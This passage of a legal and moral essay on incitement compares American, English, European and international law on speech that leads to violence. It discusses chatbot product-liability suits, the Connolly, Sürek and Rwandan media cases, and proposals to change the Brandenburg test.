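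In California, the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. In February, the Superior Court grouped that suit with others against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April, a federal judge refused to halt a parallel case over the same deaths, deciding only that the two cases could run side by side (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

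Much depends on whether a chatbot's output is speech or a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took care, and it must generally allow for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. If the output is speech, its maker can invoke the protection that defeated the claim against *Hustler*. The most influential ruling so far favours the plaintiffs, though it concerns a suicide rather than an attack. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let a Florida mother sue Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists among Conway's main holdings that the app could count as a product and that its makers owed a duty of care. Conway rejected the free speech defence "at least for now", in the words of The Star's *US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* (2025).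 The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review her reasoning.

Salib (2024) gives the fullest argument that a chatbot's output is not protected speech. He writes that when a chatbot produces a sentence, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The software has no constitutional rights, the user did not write the answer, and the company designed the system to produce countless statements that the company has never considered or endorsed. A common reply, made in Lawfare, is that users have their own rights to listen and to speak. This is a good reason to protect a chatbot's account of a war or a religion, but a weak reason to protect help with planning a murder, because nobody has a right to help in committing a crime.

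Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, argues that the law should treat AI output like a book. He relies on a case in which two people picked mushrooms with the help of an encyclopedia, ate them and needed liver transplants. An appeals court ruled in 1991 that the publisher was not liable, because product liability covers physical objects and not ideas. Tone thinks that if AI companies had to pay for every harmful answer, they would stop their systems from discussing whole subjects. He accepts that a system that coaches a user through a specific crime is a harder case, but argues that its developer usually cannot know what one user among millions intends.

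In "Negligent AI Speech" (2023), the American legal scholar Jane Bambauer focuses on whether speakers owe a duty of care. A summary of the paper from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, where she works, gives the example of a chatbot that wrongly calls a toxic mushroom safe. Before asking whether the company was careless, a court has to decide whether the company owed the user a duty of care, and courts have seldom imposed one on people who speak to the general public. Bambauer expects them to treat freely available information as a matter of "buyer beware" unless the speaker gives some kind of warranty. On that reasoning, a company that sells a chatbot as a counsellor could owe its users more than one whose chatbot answers general questions.

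Her principle fits the person who eats the mushroom much better than it fits the victims of a shooting, who read nothing and so had no chance to be wary. A reader's responsibility for his own choices may explain why he cannot sue, but it does not explain why his victims cannot. The case against a duty to them has to rest on what everyone else would lose, such as useful answers.

Some of the claims do not depend on whether the output is speech. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs object partly to what OpenAI's staff did with information they already had. In 1976 California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI is right that it has no comparable relationship with its users. It also has far more users than a therapist has patients, and a duty to report every alarming conversation would send the police after many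 harmless people. Closing an account is a less burdensome precaution. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked after his former girlfriend said that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her.

### What the successful claims had in common

When courts have held speakers liable for what listeners did, the speakers had usually offered money, advertised a service or taught a method, rather than only trying to persuade the public. In the cases of Hansen and White, and in the one that Paladin conceded, the speaker also intended a crime. The radio station and the magazine did not, but the contest rules and the words "gun for hire" made the danger obvious. The public would have lost almost nothing if the station had changed its contest or the magazine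 had refused the advertisement. Defendants have usually won when they addressed the general public and the danger was that some unknown person might act on an idea. Mckesson's case is the main exception, which is one reason six judges wanted to rehear it.

A chatbot company whose system answers a question about rifles from one of its millions of users resembles the magazine that printed the ambiguous advertisement. Once staff have read a particular user's violent scenarios and banned her, the danger is much easier to see, as it was in the "gun for hire" advertisement. The Tumbler Ridge families therefore seem to have a stronger argument about what OpenAI did after June 2025 than about the wording of any single reply.

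## Where do other countries and international courts draw the line?

Few countries protect people who advocate violence as fully as the United States does under the Brandenburg test. Brown writes in *Hate Speech Law* (2015) that it is difficult to name a country with no law restricting hate speech. English criminal law makes a good comparison because American law grew out of it. But English courts can convict a speaker who addressed nobody in particular and set no time for any crime, and for some offences prosecutors need not prove that he wanted a crime to happen.

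### Encouraging crime in England

In 1881 a London jury convicted Johann Most, a German anarchist, of encouraging murder. An article in his newspaper had celebrated the assassination of Tsar Alexander II and recommended that other rulers be killed too. The judges upheld the conviction although he was writing for the general public and had no particular assassin in mind. John Stuart Mill would presumably have opposed punishing Most, because no overt act had followed the article.

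In the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, Parliament replaced the general offence of incitement with three new ones. All three require an act that could encourage or help somebody to commit a crime. Under section 44, the speaker must intend to encourage or help, like the tenants' organiser who hopes that somebody will beat up the landlord. Under section 45, he need only believe that the crime will happen and that his words will encourage it, even if he would rather it didn't. Section 46 covers a person who believes that one of several crimes will happen but doesn't know which, such as a man who cheers his brother on, knowing that the brother is going either to burn down a rival's shop or to break the rival's legs.

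A speaker who merely thinks that a crime is possible is not guilty of any of these offences. The comedian who repeats his routine after last week's audience beat up a traffic warden is reckless, but he is guilty under section 45 only if he believes that his audience will do it again. His fans might not meet a warden on the way home, but it is enough that he believes they will attack one if they do.

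Under England's Serious Crime Act 2007, a speaker can be guilty of encouraging a crime even if nobody commits it. The maximum penalty is the same as for the crime encouraged, so encouraging murder can bring life imprisonment. During the English riots of August 2011, Jordan Blackshaw created a Facebook event inviting people to riot in the town of Northwich. Only the police turned up, and they arrested him. Perry Sutcliffe-Keenan created a similar page for Warrington and took it down the next morning, saying that it had been a joke. Each man received four years in prison, and the Court of Appeal upheld both sentences. To convict Blackshaw in the United States, a jury would have had to find both that he intended an imminent riot and that a riot was likely. It could easily have found the intent, since he had named a time and a place.

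Speakers have a defence if they can prove that they acted reasonably. The court considers how serious the expected crime was and what purpose the speaker claims. Suppose the nurse names an abusive colleague even though she is sure that a resident's son will hit him. She could argue that there was no other way to protect the residents. The legal question is close to the moral one of whether a warning is worth the risk.

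Judges and politicians have complained that these offences are complicated. In 2011 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim that section 46 was too vague to be lawful, as LCCSA's *R v (1) Omar Sadique (2) Zakir Hussain (2011)* reports. But two years later it called the offences "tortuous", and the Justice Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013) repeated the word.

Canadian law is harsher in one respect. Someone who urges another person to commit a crime is also a party to any further crime that results, if he knew or ought to have known that it was likely. A man who talks a friend into robbing a shop can therefore be guilty of the friend's assault on the shopkeeper, even if he failed to foresee it.

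### Praising terrorists

Section 1 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006, *Encouragement of terrorism*, can apply to speech that has little connection to any particular crime. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Explanation of offence* (2026) sets out the requirements. A reasonable person must be likely to understand the statement as direct or indirect encouragement of terrorism to some of its audience. The speaker must intend the statement to encourage members of the public, or be reckless about whether it will. Prosecutors need not show that it encouraged anyone. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

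In English law, indirect encouragement includes glorifying terrorism, even past terrorism, if the public could reasonably infer that they should copy it. The reviewer's example is someone who circulates a picture of Brenton Tarrant, who murdered 51 Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand, and calls him a "hero". The violence need not be imminent, so celebrating a political assassination could be a crime, although the American constitution would protect that speech.

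The offence also helps Britain meet an international obligation. According to Macdonald and Lorenzo-Dus, in *Intentional and Performative Persuasion*, a Council of Europe treaty requires its members to punish "public provocation to commit a terrorist offence".

The law's broad definition of terrorism makes the offence very wide. It covers politically motivated violence against foreign governments, and in 2007 the Court of Appeal refused to make an exception for violence against tyrannies. Someone in London who called for armed resistance to a genocidal regime, as Abba Kovner did in the Vilna ghetto, could therefore come within section 1. A prosecution would be unlikely, partly because the Attorney General would have to approve it, but a speaker who had done nothing wrong would be relying on an official's good sense.

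In *How We Should—And Shouldn't—Ban Extremist Speech*, Heinze (2025) questions whether governments can consistently punish the advocacy of illegal violence. Britain has abolished the death penalty, so executing a murderer would be illegal violence, yet people who say that a murderer doesn't deserve to live are rarely if ever prosecuted. One could distinguish them from Tarrant's admirers on the ground that they want Parliament to change the law, whereas his admirers want more massacres, but that distinction doesn't cover a man who says only that a murderer deserved to die at the hands of a vigilante. Heinze concludes that stable, prosperous democracies should not normally punish extreme opinions expressed in general terms to a live audience. He accepts controls on online platforms because he thinks the risks there are far greater.

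The government has asked the independent reviewer to consider whether section 1 needs to change. The *Terms of Reference* (2026) include how the offence should work online and why some arrests may not lead to prosecutions.

### Lucy Connolly

On 29 July 2024 a teenager murdered three children at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and a false rumour spread online that the killer was an illegal immigrant. That evening Lucy Connolly, a 41-year-old childminder with about 9,000 followers on X, called for mass deportation and wrote that people could, for all she cared, "set fire to all the fucking hotels full of the bastards". She deleted the post after about three and a half hours, but it had 310,000 views. Riots began in Southport the next day, and on 4 August a crowd attacked a hotel in Rotherham where asylum seekers were living.

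Prosecutors charged her under section 19 of the Public Order Act 1986. That section makes it a crime to publish threatening, abusive or insulting written material if the publisher intends to stir up racial hatred or if the material is likely to do so in the circumstances. The material does not have to call for violence. Parliament raised the maximum sentence from two years to seven in 2001, according to Prospect's *The weekly constitutional*.

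Connolly pleaded guilty to the intentional version. Violence mattered at sentencing because the official guidelines recommend a much longer sentence for someone who intends to incite serious violence. Both sides accepted that she belonged in that category, which has a starting point of three years. The judge raised this to three and a half years because of the tension in the country that night, then took off a quarter for her guilty plea, leaving 31 months.

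In *Lucy Connolly v R* (2025), Connolly told the Court of Appeal that she had never meant anyone to burn down a hotel, and her lawyer called her post "angry hyperbole". The judges replied that the words were "on their face an incitement to serious violence". She also claimed that her previous lawyer had not explained what she was admitting, but she had signed a note accepting that she intended to incite, and the judges did not believe her. They left the sentence unchanged.

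She pleaded guilty, so no jury considered what she meant. People usually say "for all I care" to express indifference, so a jury might have found that she was reckless about violence but did not want it. That would have been a reason for a shorter sentence, but she could still have been guilty of stirring up hatred. An American court would probably have protected the post, because she named no hotel and no time, and it is hard to show that an immediate attack was likely. English prosecutors did not have to prove that any rioter had read it.

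Other people went to prison under the same section. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Joseph Haythorne to 15 months over online material connected with the Rotherham disorder (Judiciary of England and Wales, *R v Haythorne*, 2025).

*Words of hate, streets of rage* defends laws against stirring up hatred by appealing to listeners' autonomy, which Thomas Scanlon and David Strauss had used to argue for protecting speech. The article argues that a speaker who bypasses people's rational deliberation reduces their control over what they think. This is a fair point about a lie told to a frightened crowd, but it is harder to apply to Connolly, who was mostly venting her own rage and gave her readers little to deliberate about.

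The British government began the *Independent Review of Public Order and Hate Crime Legislation* (2025) partly because many people thought the authorities applied these laws inconsistently. Lord Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor, delivered his report in May 2026. In July ministers put off publishing it until the autumn, according to the Free Speech Union's *Major policing reforms delayed until Autumn as Labour changes its leader* (2026). The union campaigns against such laws and supported Connolly's appeal.

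### The European Court of Human Rights

Britain and 45 other countries belong to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, but it allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as preventing crime. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a restriction had a basis in law, served a permitted purpose and was proportionate. If the speaker incited violence, the court gives national authorities more leeway to decide whether a restriction is necessary.

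*Sürek v. Turkey (No. 1)* (1999) arose from the war between the Turkish army and Kurdish separatists. A weekly magazine had printed two readers' letters that accused the authorities of massacres, and a Turkish court fined its owner, Kamil Sürek. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the fine by eleven votes to six. The majority thought the letters conveyed that violence was justified self-defence, and noted that one letter exposed people to possible attack by naming them. Sürek had not written the letters, but the majority held that an owner shares responsibility for what his magazine prints.

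On the same day the court ruled in favour of Münir Ceylan, a Turkish trade union leader. He had written a bitter article accusing the state of terrorism against the Kurds, but the judges found that he had not encouraged violence. The two texts made similar accusations, so the outcomes depended largely on how the judges read the tone of each. The reasoning in Sürek's case is also troubling for anyone who reports real atrocities, because a true report of a massacre can also make violence look like self-defence.

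One of the dissenters, Giovanni Bonello of Malta, wanted the court to adopt the American approach, but the majority did not require the danger to be immediate.

The court went further in *Leroy v. France* (2008). Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a weekly paper in the French Basque Country printed Denis Leroy's drawing of the collapsing towers. The caption, a parody of an advertising slogan, read "We have all dreamt of it... Hamas did it." A French court fined him 1,500 euros for condoning terrorism. Leroy said he had meant to attack American power, but the Strasbourg judges found he had glorified its violent destruction. They upheld the fine, noting how soon after the attacks the cartoon appeared, the small penalty and the risk of stirring up violence in a region with its own terrorist movement. An American court would almost certainly have protected the cartoon.

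### The six Rabat factors

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a treaty that more than 170 countries have joined, permits some restrictions on speech and requires others. Under Article 20(2), states must prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". The United States joined in 1992 on the condition that it would not have to restrict speech that its constitution protects.

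The article can cover speech that falls outside the ordinary idea of incitement, such as urging employers not to hire members of a minority, even if nobody suggests hurting them. It also excludes some speech that would ordinarily count as incitement, such as urging people to attack a landlord or the head of an AI company, unless the speaker does so out of national, racial or religious hatred.

Some governments have used vague laws against hatred to silence critics and religious minorities. Experts whom the UN human rights office had brought together tried to prevent this in the Rabat Plan of Action, which they adopted in Morocco in 2012. They recommended that courts treat speech as a crime only after considering six factors:

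- **Context:** whether the political and social situation makes violence or discrimination more likely.
- **Speaker:** the speaker's standing and influence with the audience.
- **Intent:** whether the speaker means to incite the audience against a group. Recklessness and negligence are not enough.
- **Content and form:** how direct and provocative the words are, and what kind of argument they contain.
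- **Reach:** how public the speech was, how many people received it and whether they were able to act on it.
- **Likelihood, including imminence:** whether there was a reasonable probability that the speech would lead to action against the group.

The plan is not a treaty, so courts do not have to follow it, and judges may weigh its factors differently. In Connolly's case, the context, the content and the number of people who saw the post all count heavily against her. Her standing counts in her favour, since a childminder has no authority over rioters. She admitted the intent, but it is hard to say how likely her words were to lead to an attack.

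English law is too broad by the plan's standard, because a person can commit the terrorism offence recklessly and the racial hatred offence without intending to stir up hatred. But the plan would allow some prosecutions that the Brandenburg test rules out, because under the plan the judge considers imminence as part of likelihood instead of requiring it.

### Julius Streicher and incitement to genocide

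Julius Streicher published *Der Stürmer*, a German weekly devoted to hatred of Jews, from 1923. The international tribunal at Nuremberg sentenced him to death in 1946 for crimes against humanity, although he had not organised the Holocaust and had lost his Nazi Party offices in 1940. He had repeatedly called for the extermination of the Jews, and the judges found that he had kept publishing after learning of the mass killings from a Swiss Jewish newspaper. They did not identify any murderer who had acted because of *Der Stürmer*.

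The same tribunal acquitted Hans Fritzsche, a well-known radio commentator. His broadcasts were antisemitic, but the judges concluded that he had wanted to build support for Hitler and the war, not to incite atrocities. The two men differed in their purposes and in how openly they had called for killing.

In 1948 the Genocide Convention made "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" a crime in its own right. Genocide means killing, or certain other acts, committed with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The inciter must share that intent, so a broadcaster who spreads hatred only to gain listeners is not guilty of this crime, even if people are killed as a result.

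Incitement to genocide is a crime even if no killing follows, because the convention is meant to prevent genocide as well as punish it, and prosecutors who had to wait for the murders could not prevent them. In 1998 the UN tribunal for Rwanda added, in the case of the mayor Jean-Paul Akayesu, that genocide is so grave that inciting it deserves punishment even when the incitement fails. The rule also means that prosecutors do not have to prove how many killings a radio station such as RTLM caused, which researchers still dispute.

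### The trial of the Rwandan broadcasters

In the "Media case", the tribunal tried two founders of RTLM, the historian Ferdinand Nahimana and the politician Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, together with Hassan Ngeze, editor of the newspaper *Kangura*. In 2003 the judges convicted all three of genocide, conspiracy, incitement and crimes against humanity. Nahimana and Ngeze received life sentences and Barayagwiza 35 years.

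The appeal judges narrowed the trial judgment in November 2007. The tribunal could try only crimes committed in 1994, and the trial judges had avoided this limit by treating earlier articles and broadcasts as part of an incitement that continued until the killing began. The appeal judges held that incitement is complete as soon as someone speaks or publishes, even if the effects last much longer. Earlier material could therefore help to explain what the defendants meant in 1994, but it could not be the basis of a conviction for incitement. If other courts apply the same reasoning to online posts, a post that stays up for a year would not become a new incitement each time somebody reads it.

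The appeal judges also distinguished hate speech from a direct call for genocide. A direct call may be implicit if its audience understands it, so "go to work" could count as one in Rwanda in 1994. But a broadcast that only encourages contempt for a group, or prepares listeners to accept violence later, is not direct incitement. The judges were not satisfied that RTLM had directly called for genocide before 6 April, when the president's assassination set off the killing, but many broadcasts after that date plainly did. In June a presenter told listeners how to recognise the enemy by appearance: "Just look at his small nose and then break it."

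The judges overturned Nahimana's convictions for genocide and conspiracy because the prosecution had not proved that he took part in making the later broadcasts. They upheld his conviction for incitement because he had the power to stop his staff and did not use it. Part of the evidence for that power was that he had once intervened to end the station's on-air attacks on UN peacekeepers. The judges reduced his sentence to 30 years.

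The judges overturned Barayagwiza's conviction for incitement because he no longer controlled RTLM after 6 April. They upheld other convictions based on his dealings with militants at roadblocks, and sentenced him to 32 years. They also upheld Ngeze's conviction for incitement because of what *Kangura* printed in 1994, and changed his sentence to 35 years.

The judges disagreed about speech that fell short of a direct call. The majority held that hate speech during a campaign of mass violence could form part of the separate crime of persecution. Theodor Meron, an American judge, dissented because he thought this punished speech that international law does not make criminal. He feared that governments would use the precedent against their opponents.

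### The standards compared

English law has three rows in this table because its offences have different requirements.

| Standard | Speaker's state of mind | Must the harm be imminent? | Must it be likely? | Must it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American incitement (Brandenburg test) | Intention | Yes | Yes | No |
| English law: encouraging crime | Intention, or belief that the crime will happen and that the words will encourage it | No | No, but the words must be capable of encouraging the crime | No |
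| English law: encouraging terrorism | Intention or recklessness | No | No, but a reasonable person must be likely to understand the words as encouragement | No |
| English law: stirring up racial hatred | Intention, or no intention if hatred is likely | No | Only if intention is not proved, and the harm is hatred, not violence | No |
| Rabat Plan of Action | Intention | Not always, but it counts towards likelihood | Yes, a reasonable probability | No |
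| Direct and public incitement to genocide | Intention to destroy the group | No | No | No |

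## Why do the moral and legal answers differ, and should they?

An American jury that believed Henry II knew what his knights were likely to do would still have to acquit him of incitement, but hardly anyone who believed this would think him blameless for Becket's death. This table compares the speakers in the five opening cases as if each had spoken under today's law. It covers only criminal law, so anyone the editor or the nurse falsely accused could still sue.

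| Speaker | Moral judgement | American rules | English rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orator outside the corn dealer's house | Seriously at fault if he wants an attack or sees that one is likely | Guilty if he intends an immediate attack and one is likely | Guilty if he intends to encourage an attack or believes that one will follow |
| Editor who prints the same charge | Blameless if careful, at fault if careless | Protected | No offence unless he intends or expects an attack |
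| Henry II | Gravely at fault if he wanted the killing, less so if he was reckless | Not incitement, but perhaps solicitation if he wanted the killing | Guilty if he wanted the killing or believed the knights would carry it out |
| Salman Rushdie | Not to blame | Protected | No offence |
| Ayatollah Khomeini | Gravely to blame | Probably not incitement, since he set no time, but probably solicitation | Guilty of encouraging murder |
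| Nurse who accuses her colleagues | Blameless if careful, at fault if careless | Protected | No offence unless she intends or expects an attack, and even if she only expects one she may have acted reasonably |

How carefully the editor and the nurse checked their facts matters a great deal to the moral verdicts on them, but makes almost no difference to whether either country would prosecute them. The American legal scholar Krotoszynski (2024) points out that Henry was too far away for his words to have produced imminent action. Donald Trump's crowd could act at once on 6 January 2021, but it had heard no clear call for a specific crime. Krotoszynski doubts that these obstacles matter much, because a savvy prosecutor would look to charge either man with offences such as solicitation or conspiracy instead of incitement.

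### Where morality and law come apart

In June 2015 Dylann Roof, a 21-year-old white supremacist, sat through an hour of Bible study at a black church in Charleston, South Carolina, then shot nine people dead. In his manifesto, Roof pointed to the website of the Council of Conservative Citizens, which listed crimes by black Americans against white Americans and defended segregation. Howard notes that people who publish white supremacist material online can face prosecution in Canada, Germany or Britain, whereas American law protects them. He claims only that, for all we know, Roof would not have come to hold such views without sites like this one. That uncertainty matters much more if we blame the council for the nine deaths than if we blame it for presenting crimes by individuals as evidence that a whole race was dangerous.

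"It was legal" is an especially weak defence for people in power, because moral duties vary with a speaker's position and the legal rule does not. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Incitement and Ordinary Speakers; Duty and Political Leaders*, posted the day after the Capitol riot, concluded that the Constitution probably protected Trump's speech. It defended that result, arguing that a rule strict enough to convict him could also convict activists for racial equality or gun rights whose followers turned violent. But a president's job includes preventing riots, above all by his own supporters, and the post called Trump's conduct "a massive and unjustifiable failure" as a public servant.

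The opposite mismatch, in which the law can punish speech that many people admire, is less familiar. In May 1854 the abolitionists Theodore Parker and Wendell Phillips spoke at a meeting in Boston about Anthony Burns, a fugitive slave whom federal officers were holding in the courthouse. That night a crowd tried to break in and free him, and a guard died in the fight. Prosecutors charged both speakers, but a judge later threw out the charges. Someone who had told that audience to free Burns at once would have met all three requirements of the Brandenburg test, because the test does not depend on whether the law the listeners break is just. Many people today would admire that speaker, at least if he had told the crowd not to hurt anybody.

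English law creates the same difficulty for anyone who urges armed resistance to a foreign tyrant, because doing so can count as encouraging terrorism. The law could also have been used against a novelist like Rushdie. In 1990 English judges refused to let a Muslim campaigner prosecute him for blasphemy, but only because the offence protected Christianity alone. Parliament did not abolish the offence until 2008.

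A ban on advocating crime cannot be fairer than the laws that define those crimes. Sykes, who advised African governments on free speech before joining the ACLU, reports that Uganda refused to register organisations defending gay people because their aims conflicted with existing law.

### Reasons for punishing less than we blame

People who defend lenient incitement laws seldom claim that the speakers are innocent. Most of their reasons concern the side effects of punishment, which cannot make a speaker any less at fault. Some of these reasons also count against condemning speakers in public, since that makes them suffer too.

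A law against harmful speech can also silence harmless speakers who fear being wrongly convicted, which is known as a chilling effect. Suppose 110 care workers suspect abuse, and ten of them have not checked their facts. A new law against careless accusations silences those ten, but it also deters half of the hundred careful workers, who cannot be sure that a court will believe them. The law has prevented ten careless accusations and fifty careful ones.

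Howard explains that many legal scholars want the law to prohibit only some harmful speech, so that it doesn't deter legitimate speech. One way to do this is to require proof of intention, since someone who makes an accusation carefully has little reason to fear such a law. But nobody knows how many people a given rule deters, and Leslie Kendrick argued in 2013 that courts rely on guesswork.

The ten careless workers are still to blame. But a worker may fear her colleagues' contempt as much as a fine, so the same considerations give her colleagues a reason to find out what she checked before they denounce her.

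**Mistakes by juries.** Anthony Elonis posted on Facebook that it was illegal for him to say he wanted to kill his wife, then described how someone might do it. A jury convicted him of making threats after the judge told it that his intention did not matter. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2015, but an appeals court later restored it because the evidence of his state of mind was so clear. The jury probably reached the right verdict, but its instructions would also have allowed it to convict a man who was joking.

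People who judge a speaker from a newspaper report usually know less than a jury does, so they should be cautious too. But they are not deciding whether to imprison him. If there is a 70 per cent chance that a speaker wanted violence, imprisoning ten such speakers means imprisoning about three who did not. The same odds are a good reason not to invite him to address another rally.

**Abuse by governments.** After the 1994 genocide, Rwanda passed broad laws against inciting and denying genocide, and Sykes reports that the government has used them against many opponents. Tanzania adopted a law in 2015 meant to deal with incitement and fraud online, and two years later a court convicted a man under it for calling the president an "imbecile" on social media. In the United States, South Dakota created special penalties for encouraging unlawful protest, without requiring intent, likelihood or imminence.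 The law was aimed at opponents of an oil pipeline. In 2019 a federal judge blocked it, and the state agreed not to enforce it.

Distrust of governments has nothing to do with how guilty a speaker is. Howard adds that it cannot explain why even a trustworthy government should respect free speech. It is a stronger reason to protect speech in Tanzania than in a country with independent courts, although no one can be sure who will control those courts in twenty years.

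The difficulty of proving that words caused an attack mainly protects speakers from lawsuits, not from prosecution for incitement. Quillette's *The Problem With Linking Censorship to Incitement* asks how anyone could quantify the responsibility a speaker shares with a criminal. It suggests that people find personal responsibility intuitive because it tidies up a messy business. That tidiness is useful to a judge, but blame is not a fixed total to be divided, so we can conclude that a speaker did wrong without calculating anyone's share.

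Intention is hard to prove, which should make outsiders as well as courts hesitate to blame a speaker. But this difficulty does not excuse speakers in their own minds. Henry, for example, knew whether he had wanted Becket dead, even if nobody else could prove it.

**A right to do wrong.** This is the only one of the five reasons that concerns what others owe the speaker. Kristian Skagen Ekeli holds that citizens have a right to express any political or religious view in public debate, even an immoral one. Wong, in *Compossible Rights Must Restrict Speech*, objects that a right without limits would contradict itself. Everyone's right to speak is a claim that others must not interfere. If Ann's right covered sending a mob to silence Ben, she could destroy Ben's right by exercising her own. Wong concludes that the right never included such speech, so police who stop Ann enforce Ben's right without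 infringing hers.

Wong's argument shows that the right needs some limit, but not whether the limit should be as narrow as the American one, since a state that punished only calls for immediate attacks would already protect Ben from the mob. Ekeli himself sometimes makes an exception for speech that directly violates other people's basic rights. Whoever is correct, a right against interference would not make the speaker innocent.

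### From a moral charge to a ban

Someone who wants to ban a kind of speech therefore has to show more than that the speech is wrong. On Howard's account, a ban must not burden the speaker too heavily for what he did, its side effects on other people must be acceptable, and there must be no gentler way to prevent the harm.

Suppose a legislature wants to punish comedians who recklessly stir up violence. A fine would be fair to the one who repeats his routine about traffic wardens at the club. But it might lead other comedians to stop telling jokes that endanger nobody, and it would be unnecessary if the club could cancel the show. Either objection could be reason enough to reject the fine, but the comedian would be just as reckless.

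The reasons for leniency are strongest when the speaker is careless or reckless, because courts can easily mistake an honest accuser for a careless one, and weakest when the speaker plainly wants somebody dead. A man who tells the public to kill a named doctor whenever they get the chance has made his intention clear, and punishing him would hardly deter honest critics of the doctor. The best remaining argument for protecting him is that governments might abuse the power to punish such speech, but American law already accepts that risk when it punishes solicitation. So the law should punish less than morality condemns, but the imminence requirement seems too lenient toward someone like him.

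### Proposals to change the Brandenburg test

At a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, one of the white nationalists drove his car into a crowd of opponents, killing a woman. In *Incitement in an Era of Populism* (2020), Richard Ashby Wilson, an anthropologist and legal scholar, and Jordan Kiper argue that social media and an increase in hate crimes have put the Brandenburg test under severe strain. They mainly object that courts have no guidance on deciding whether words are likely to cause an immediate crime, so judges rely on rules of thumb and misleading metaphors. They propose a checklist of risk factors drawn from behavioural research.

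In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *When Hate Speech Leads to Violence*, Wilson said that listeners are more likely to act if the speaker is a charismatic political figure who uses graphic images and powerful stories from history. They are also more likely to act if they face economic and political uncertainty, or if the speaker names something they can do straight away. Wilson thinks prosecutors now avoid incitement cases because they don't know what evidence they need, and that this emboldens people who incite hate crimes.

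Evidence is a better basis for a verdict than a judge's hunch, but a checklist that measures how strongly a speaker moves people will pick out effective leaders of every kind. Martin Luther King in Birmingham, for example, was a charismatic leader who drew on history, addressed people in great uncertainty and told them what to do next. Wilson and Kiper could answer that their checklist covers only how likely a speech is to cause lawbreaking, and that prosecutors would still have to prove the speaker intended it. That requirement gives some protection, but King did urge people to break the law by marching in defiance of a court order.

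Wilson and Kiper test their framework on *Sines v. Kessler*, a lawsuit by people injured at Charlottesville. In 2021 a jury awarded the victims about $26 million, although judges later cut the sum heavily. The jury relied mainly on Virginia's law against conspiracy, and the evidence included messages in which organisers discussed violence beforehand. So victims can sometimes win under existing law if the planning has left a record, but a popular speaker who plans nothing with anyone leaves no such record.

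Dorf on Law's *Incitement, Imminence, and Free Speech* (2021) goes further and calls the requirement of imminence obsolete. It gives the example of a post, written in January 2021, urging people to shoot Joe Biden at a speech on 17 January. If the speech were on 17 December, the post would be more dangerous, because more people would see it in time. That is a good objection to treating delay as harmless, but delay also gives the police time to find the post's author, whom they could probably charge with solicitation or threatening Biden.

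Sykes argues for leaving the test alone because judges can already consider the context of an online post, and because relaxing the requirement of likelihood would make speakers worry about what some unknown person might do in the distant future. He thinks the reformers' best idea is to measure imminence from the moment a listener reads the post. He would want to study the effects of that first, though he notes that prosecutors would struggle to prove what somebody intended by a post years earlier. In December 2019, before the attacks on the Capitol and in Buffalo, Sykes also wrote that there was "no epidemic" of online incitement. He was comparing the amount of violence with the vast amount of communication online. The comparison shows that most posts are harmless, which nobody disputes.

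Another proposal concerns lawsuits against protest leaders, such as the one against DeRay Mckesson. Inazu argues in *Incitement, Enthusiasm, and the Dangers of Negligent Protest* that leaders should not be liable just because violence was foreseeable. He would require recklessness, meaning the leader was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This would bring the law closer to ordinary moral judgement. But it might not protect Mckesson from liability, since he admitted knowing that blocking highways could lead to violence, and it could make Trump liable even if he was merely indifferent to what his crowd did. Jurors would also have to decide whether a protest was worth the risk. Those who dislike the cause will tend to think it was not, a danger the stricter test reduces.

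*Rethinking the Heckler's Veto After Charlottesville*, an essay in the Virginia Law Review's online edition, proposes a modified version of the incitement test for speakers who provoke violence rather than encourage it. It argues that the law now treats the two kinds of speaker differently without justification, since it may never let officials stop a speaker because of the other side's reaction. But the danger of a heckler's veto is a good reason for the difference.

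### Dismissal, removal and public condemnation

Even without prosecution, people can impose heavy penalties on a speaker. Sykes points out that the First Amendment protects private people who ridicule a speaker or refuse him a platform. After Charlie Kirk's assassination in September 2025, employers across the United States fired or suspended people for their posts about it.

The First Amendment restrains the government even as an employer, so public employees could sue, and they had a useful precedent. In 1981 a clerk in a Texas constable's office heard that someone had shot President Ronald Reagan and said, "If they go for him again, I hope they get him." The constable fired her, but in 1987 the Supreme Court ruled for her five to four, partly because she had no public role.

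Many of the employees who sued over posts about Kirk have done well. *People fired over Charlie Kirk posts get big payouts* (Huo, 2026) reported that several had won settlements, including Maria Ruhtenberg, a lawyer in Iowa's public defender's office whom the state had fired and then reinstated. About a week later, The New York Sun's *Professor Reaches $1.9 Million Settlement After Being Fired Over Post* reported a settlement roughly double all the others combined.

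In August 2026, a Florida administrative judge recommended that a suspended teacher return to work with back pay (Goñi-Lessan, 2026, *Florida court says teacher who made Kirk comments should be reinstated*). The teacher had criticised Kirk's defence of gun rights in a private post. She deleted it in less than an hour, but others had already copied and spread it (WFSU, 2026, *A judge sides with a Florida teacher*). In October, another judge recommended dropping a misconduct case against a teacher who, unlike the first, had celebrated the killing (Goñi-Lessan, 2026, *Court suggests Florida teacher shouldn't be punished for celebrating Charlie Kirk's death*).

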